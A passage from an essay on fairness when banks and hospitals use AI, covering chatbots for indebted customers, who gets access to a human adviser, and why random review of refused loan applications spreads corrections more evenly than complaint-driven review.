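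Chatbots have similar benefits and dangers for bank customers in debt. Someone who is ashamed of missed payments may find it easier to type the truth than to say it aloud. But suppose she has €90 a month left after rent and food, and agrees to repay €250 a month because she wants the conversation to end. A good adviser might hear her hesitate and ask what she can afford. A chatbot could also ask, refuse to set up a plan she can't afford, and offer her a call. The bank should judge both advisers and chatbots by whether customers can keep up the payments.

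No matter how good the model is, chat also works badly for some people, such as a man with dementia who loses track of the conversation or a customer who can't read well. Banks shouldn't use age to identify them. *Listening to Patients’ Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care* found that people over 65 were more comfortable with AI in health care than younger adults, and that comfort was also higher among people with higher incomes and better digital skills. Asking each customer how she prefers to communicate would be more reliable than going by age.

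### Who gets a person

Some companies already sell human attention as an extra. Yang and colleagues contrast Wealthfront's fully automated advisory service with Vanguard's, which also gives clients access to human experts. There is a good case for allowing this. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that automated advisers gave cheap, diversified portfolios to people with small balances or no earlier access to an adviser. If every client had to have a human adviser, many of these people might get no advice.

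The savings-bank experiment complicates this defence. Customers who thought the advice came from AI alone followed it less and earned less, even though the advice was about as good. If only wealthier customers get a banker, poorer ones could receive equally good advice and benefit less from it. In the earlier thought experiment, the unfairness is instead to people who pay for a human reviewer, because they get worse decisions.

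It is fair to charge people for dealing with a human when they want convenience or company, but unfair when a bank customer needs someone to correct the bank's mistake, stop a theft or help with a debt they can't pay. A hospital likewise shouldn't charge extra for a doctor to explain a cancer diagnosis.

Offering human review only to people who complain is free, but it favours those who are confident and know the rules. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants in each of two neighbourhoods, including 100 by mistake in each. In the first neighbourhood 40% of refused applicants complain, and in the second 10% do. If wrongly refused applicants complain at the same rates as the others, staff who correct 80% of the mistakes they review would correct 32 in the first neighbourhood and 8 in the second.

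| | Reviews | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints, first neighbourhood | 400 | 32 | 68 |
| Complaints, second neighbourhood | 100 | 8 | 92 |
| Random sample, each neighbourhood | 250 | 20 | 80 |

If the bank instead chose its 500 reviews at random, it would correct as many mistakes in total and divide the benefit equally. In practice, complaints may find more mistakes per review, because people with a wrong decision have more reason to complain and often bring new facts. But a bank that looks only at complaints will learn mostly about mistakes in the first neighbourhood, so it should review a random sample as well. It should also phone some refused applicants who haven't complained, because a call can give them a hearing as well as correct a wrong decision, and a random review doesn't give anyone a hearing.

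Some rights, including a loan applicant's right to a review, depend on a request, and few people will ask for a human reviewer if they don't know that software was involved. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly half of the adults in Pew's survey weren't sure whether AI had already played a part in their care.

Patients who refuse AI could also get worse care. Temsah and colleagues warn of a "second-class" tier in which these patients wait longer and their doctors have less support. Some have good reason to refuse, because nobody has tested the tool on people who share their language or background. They would then get worse care because the hospital failed to test it. If the hospital did test the tool, it could either show these patients that it works for people like them or stop using it on them.
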